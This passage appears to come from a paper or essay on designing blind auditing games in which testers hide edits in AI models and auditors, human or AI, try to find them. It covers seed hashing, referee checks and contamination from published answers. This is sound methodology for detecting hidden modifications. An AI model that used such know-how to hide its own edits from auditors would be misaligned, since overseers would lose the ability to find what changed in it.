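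From the start, the tester can publish the scoring code and the programs that generate the ordinary families of edits, but not the random seed that picks the particular edits. Builders can then practise on similar edits and criticise the method. The tester can also publish a hash of the seed and the hidden families before the test and reveal the files afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that they did not change. The hash doesn't show that the hidden edits were well made, so an independent referee should check a sample of them before the test.

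Publishing the answers afterwards lets others repeat the analysis, but the test can no longer be run blind. Taylor and colleagues released their models, so a new blind game would need new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that people cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, and that other researchers have replaced human auditors with AI agents for this reason. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last, but a newer model may have been trained on the published answers. Tests that use a newer model as the auditor should therefore use edits that the tester made after that model's training data ends.
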